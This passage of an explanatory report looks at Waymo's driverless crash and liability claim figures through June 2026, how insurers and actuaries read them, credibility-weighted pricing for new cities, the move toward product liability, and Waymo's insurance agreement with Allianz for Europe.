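| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| All cities studied | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

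Austin's 4% increase comes from too small a sample to mean much. San Francisco is harder to explain, because it is among Waymo's worst cities by one measure and its best by the other. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggested that uneven police reporting might be responsible. If San Francisco police record fewer minor crashes than police elsewhere, human drivers there will look safer than they are.

Waymo reports similar injury crash rates for its cars in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but its human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Any percentage comparing the two for a single city therefore depends heavily on how researchers estimate the human rate there.

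### Waymo's crash figures to June 2026

In Waymo's latest data, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. To estimate how often human drivers have injury crashes, Waymo assumes that 32% of such crashes go unreported. It admits that this national figure may not fit its cities. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

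The airbag figure needs no such adjustment. The Argument pointed out that it is also less open to the objection about empty cars, because an airbag can deploy with nobody inside.

The reductions differ greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these make up about half of its remaining injury crashes. In most of them, the Waymo was probably the car in front. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars of all companies were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. Crashes in which a Waymo is hit from behind add to its injury crash count but rarely lead to a liability claim against it, which helps explain why its claims are further below the human rate than its crashes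 are.

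## How insurers and actuaries read the findings

Insurers cannot set a price from the number of claims alone. The cost they expect per mile depends on two quantities:

expected claim cost per mile = claim frequency × claim severity

The Waymo and Swiss Re study reports only claim frequency. If a driverless fleet had 90% fewer claims than human drivers, but each claim cost three times as much on average, its expected cost would be 0.1 × 3, or 0.3 times the human figure, a reduction of 70%.

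With 92% fewer injury claims, Waymo would lose its cost advantage only if its average injury claim cost about 12.5 times as much as a human driver's. If the reduction were 72%, the low end of the confidence interval, about 3.6 times as much would be enough.

Severity could rise or fall. A car that brakes sooner does less damage when it hits something, but a jury may award more against a technology company than against a motorist. One very large award could also outweigh everything else. A $100 million award would come to almost $4 a mile over the study's 25.3 million miles, and still 37 cents a mile over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026.

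Neither Waymo nor any insurer appears to have published what Waymo pays for insurance. The nearest public figure is a Goldman Sachs estimate, reported by Fortune (2025) and Carrier Management (2025), which puts insurance for autonomous vehicles at about $0.50 a mile in 2025, falling to about $0.23 in 2040. At $0.50 a mile, insuring the study's 25.3 million miles would have cost about $12.7 million, or over $1.1 million for each of the eleven claims. The estimate is not specific to Waymo, but if it is roughly right for the company, insurers must be charging mostly for something other than the claims in the study, such as repairs to the cars themselves or the risk of a very large damages award.

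### The favourable reading

Musselwhite (2024), in *Waymo shows 90% fewer claims than advanced human-driven vehicles*, quoted Swiss Re's Ali Shahkarami, who called the results promising and said that insurance data could provide the framework for widespread adoption. Chris Moore, president of Apollo ibott, a Lloyd's of London insurance syndicate, called the 90% reduction against newer cars "a staggering benchmark". That figure applies to injury claims. For injury and property damage claims together, Waymo had 11 against an expected 84, a reduction of 87%.

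Swiss Re has competing business interests in the subject. The company has reinsured motor policies since 1901, according to its *Shifting gears in a changing landscape*. A trusted method for assessing driverless cars would help it sell cover for them, but a large fall in crashes could shrink the premiums it shares in. Wells (2026) reported in *Fitch warns of structural shift as AV liability moves toward manufacturers* that personal and commercial motor insurance together bring in about 44% of US property and casualty premiums. The rating agency Fitch still expects only a modest effect on motor insurers' credit over the next decade.

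Press accounts differ on whether Waymo paid for the study. Fortune said Waymo commissioned it, while Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* described it as an unpaid partnership. Engadget's description fits better with the research collaboration Waymo and Swiss Re announced in 2022.

Apollo has a more direct interest because it sells insurance for driverless cars, and it has its own claims data. In William Blair's *Autonomous Vehicles and the Evolving Auto Insurance Market*, a 2026 discussion for investors, Moore said that Apollo had insured its first autonomous vehicle in 2015 and that its records supported a fall in collision frequency of up to 90%. Moore added that not every collision leads to a claim and that severity is harder to model. Apollo treats its data as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the figure, which limits its value as confirmation.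 When the host asked about injuries, Andrew Robinson, chief executive of Apollo's owner, Skyward, said the results had been very good but declined to give details.

Robinson also told investors that the US personal motor insurance market could shrink from half a trillion dollars to $50 billion, and that Skyward would be happy with 20% or 25% of that. This calculation applies the 90% fall in collisions to premiums, and Robinson acknowledged that it left out changes in the cost of each claim. If each claim cost three times as much, the market would shrink to $150 billion.

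Moore argued that a driverless fleet is in some ways simpler to insure than an ordinary one, because an insurer assesses one driver instead of hundreds. But the cars also share that driver's faults. Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, described how blackouts in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights and overloaded Waymo's software, causing gridlock. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, whereas a bad software release could produce many claims at once. The confidence intervals calculated from the study's eleven claims assume that this does not happen.

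### What other insurers want to know

The main US trade bodies are more cautious. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) has more than 1,300 members, which write 53% of the country's motor insurance. According to Washington (2026) in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, NAMIC said in July 2026 that insurers still needed credible loss data on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before they could rate automated miles differently from human ones. The Waymo and Swiss Re study supplies data on frequency but not on severity or repair costs, and its only evidence on causation is whether an insurer accepted responsibility.

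The *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (NAMIC, 2026), submitted to a US Senate committee in February, is "cautiously optimistic" about driverless cars but mentions doubts about whether industry-reported data is complete and reliable. NAMIC supports a bill that would require companies to report their total mileage, collisions with injuries and unplanned stoppages. It also wants insurers to have data they can use for underwriting and rating.

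Repair costs are a particular worry. In *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact*, an analysis for NAMIC, Odom (2025) cited a 96.4% rise in the total cost of motor repairs since 2009 and blamed the technology in modern cars. If a Waymo scrapes a sedan, its liability insurer pays to repair the sedan but not the Waymo's sensors, which limits the effect on Waymo's liability claims. The sensors become a liability cost when a human driver hits the Waymo and that driver's insurer has to pay. Moore also expects claims for lost business, because a driverless taxi can work 22 or 23 hours a day. NAMIC's members could therefore face more expensive claims even if Waymo causes very few.

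The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) focuses on what happens after a crash. In *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), a July presentation to state legislators, it argued that insurers need to know which driving system and software a car carries and whether the system was engaged. It wants crash data, images and video made available to regulators, insurers and the people involved "on reasonable terms". It also proposes a separate insurance requirement for makers of driving systems, which would apply while the system is driving.

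British insurers have similar complaints. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, a motor safety centre, told Insurance Times (2026) that current claims arrangements would not work, because nothing obliges an operator to give insurers its data after an incident. By the time an insurer gets the data, the operator may have deleted part of it, and claims staff may not understand the rest.

The NAMIC and APCIA documents do not discuss the Waymo and Swiss Re study, so they do not rebut it. Both associations have commercial reasons to want the data, because their members compete with specialists such as Apollo. But their complaint about access is fair. Skyward's Robinson told investors that Apollo was Uber's sole insurance partner for driverless cars and that "nobody else gets the data". An insurer outside such a partnership has only the published claim counts and the federal crash reports.

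### Setting a rate for a new city

Even an insurer with full access would have trouble turning Waymo's record into a rate for a city where the cars have never driven. Doyeon Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* treats this as a problem of credibility, the weight an insurer gives to a customer's own record as against the average of a wider group. Here each city has its own record, and the group is all the cities:

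estimated rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

Z = w ÷ (w + K)

Z is the credibility weight, between 0 and 1, and w is the number of miles driven in the city. K is larger when a city's rate varies more from one period to the next, which makes any one record less informative, and smaller when cities differ more consistently from one another. A city whose mileage equals K gets a weight of one half.

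Jang applied the formula to 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026. The average for the four cities was 5.59 crashes per million miles, the unit used for all rates in the table.

| | Miles (millions) | City's own rate | Weight (Z) | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
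| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin had by far the highest crash rate, but its estimate is close to the average because it had so few miles. The weights imply that K is about 56 million miles. A new city has no miles and therefore a weight of zero, so an insurer would charge it the average. A first million miles without a crash would get a weight of under 2% and lower the estimate from 5.59 to about 5.49. A city would need about 500 million miles to reach a weight of 90%, well over what Waymo had driven in all its cities by June 2026.

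These weights come from federal crash reports, not from Swiss Re's claims. The reported crashes are about thirteen times as frequent per mile as the liability claims in the 2024 study. At that study's rate, Phoenix would have had about 20 claims over the same miles and Austin about three. Chance affects such small counts more, so weights calculated from claims would probably be even lower.

The formula can also be too cautious. Phoenix had 134 crashes, enough to estimate its rate to within about 17% if only chance affects the count. The estimate of 4.37 would imply 204 crashes. Phoenix's weight is below one half because Jang found large variation between quarters and software versions within each city. Some of that variation may not be real, since Waymo does not publish how many miles each version drove.

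Jang's main proposal is to let a new city borrow most from the cities it resembles, instead of from a plain average. A computer model compares them by features such as road layout, intersections and the number of people on foot. Boston, for example, borrows mainly from San Francisco. The resulting forecasts are very wide:

| | Median forecast, crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
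| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20–3.94 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14–8.28 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05–11.35 |

An insurer should not use the forecasts as they stand. The top of Miami's range is about 250 times the bottom, which is too wide to be much help in setting a premium. The medians are also surprisingly low, given that none of the four existing cities had a rate below 2.90. The forecasts appear to leave out the effect of the software version that nearly all the cars were running, and in the fitted model that version raises the crash rate about sixfold.

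It is also not yet clear that matching cities by resemblance improves on simpler methods. When Jang left out each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three, the resemblance model did no better than one that treated all cities as interchangeable. Both did far better than applying a single rate everywhere. Simulations suggested that a study would need about twelve cities, with 40 events in each, to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over a simpler measure of resemblance. Waymo now operates in more than twelve cities, but at the 2024 study's claim rate, it would have to drive about 93 million miles in each to produce 40 liability claims.

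Ordinary credibility methods assume that risk stays much the same over time, which is roughly true of a population of human drivers, but Jang regards each software release as a sudden change in the risk. Moore was more optimistic, telling investors that every mile is better than the one before because the system learns from it. Updates may well make the cars safer on average, but an insurer also has to allow for one that makes them less safe. Jang could not measure how much the risk changes between releases, because about 99% of the crash records carried the same version label.

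### From motor insurance to product liability

A motor liability claim usually depends on whether a driver was careless. When software is driving, an injured person's lawyer can argue instead that a company designed or tested its product badly. Actuaries have long expected this to move some claims from motor insurance to product liability, with larger awards. Actuarial Review cites a Florida jury's nine-figure award against Tesla in 2025 over a 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system. Most of the sum was punitive damages, intended to punish the company rather than compensate the victims. The case is an imperfect guide to Waymo's risk, because a person was driving with Autopilot's assistance and the jury partly blamed Tesla's marketing for that driver's inattention.

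Waymo develops the driving system and also runs the taxi service, so either kind of claim would probably reach the same company. For Waymo, the change would affect the size of awards more than who pays them. It would also matter for later versions of the study, because a comparison that counted only motor claims would miss any that insurers handled under a product policy.

Moore expects lawyers to argue that a company should have run one more test before putting its cars on the road. In the William Blair discussion, Moore suggested that ride-hailing platforms such as Uber could defend themselves by showing that their driverless cars crash far less often than their human drivers. That evidence might persuade a jury that the company acted responsibly overall. It would be less useful against a claim that a specific fault the company could have fixed injured someone.

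Existing policies also fit driverless cars poorly. Motor policies pay for accidents, and Moore warned that an insurer might argue that software acts intentionally and so does not have accidents. Product liability policies normally limit the total paid across all claims, which suits a large fleet badly. In slides published by Swiss Re (2022), Apollo ibott had asked which policy should apply and how to treat punitive damages. Apollo ibott's answer is a single policy that combines motor and product cover and charges by the mile.

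APCIA thinks existing state liability systems can adapt if insurers get the data they need. It opposes both blanket immunity for manufacturers and strict liability, under which an owner or manufacturer would have to pay even if no one proved carelessness.

### What insurers have done

Some insurers already sell cover on the assumption that automated driving is safer. In March 2026, Apollo (2026) and the broker Marsh announced a programme for the companies that supply Uber with driverless cars. The programme puts these companies under one master policy at what Apollo called "preferred rates, reflecting their unique safety performance", though Apollo did not publish the rates. According to Actuarial Review, the US insurer Lemonade rewards drivers for miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which a person still has to supervise.

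Other insurers have pulled back. Coverager's *Lockton and Apollo launch autonomous vehicle insurance program* reported that traditional insurers were excluding driverless risks or raising the size of loss at which their cover begins. Apollo and the broker Lockton responded with a program offering $25 million of cover to businesses that work with driverless car companies.

In September 2026, Waymo announced an agreement with Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, for its planned European service. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reported that the two companies will develop insurance and online claims handling, study safety and plan how to recover vehicles. The planned cover includes fleet, general liability and product liability policies. The work will start in Germany, where Waymo plans to open a commercial service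 in Munich at the end of 2027. ntv's *Waymo plant Robotaxi-Start in München und Berlin* (2026) reported that Berlin would probably follow. Waymo's Tilia Gode, a co-author of the claims studies, said the agreement would pair the company's "proven U.S. safety record" with European expertise in risk and claims.

That record may not carry over directly, because German law assigns liability differently. Trüstedt, who heads Allianz's global property and casualty business, explained in *Liability and Safety* that a vehicle's owner is strictly liable, so a victim only has to show that the vehicle caused the harm while in operation. The owner's insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Trüstedt wants to keep this system for driverless cars because victims would not have to prove a fault in the software.

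Under such rules, some crashes that would not add to Waymo's claim count in Arizona or California could lead to a paid claim in Germany. The same would be true for human drivers, but Waymo's advantage could still look smaller. In the US data, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims but only 71% fewer injury crashes, and the reduction in German claims might be closer to the crash figure. Waymo and Allianz may publish joint research once the European service has produced enough data.
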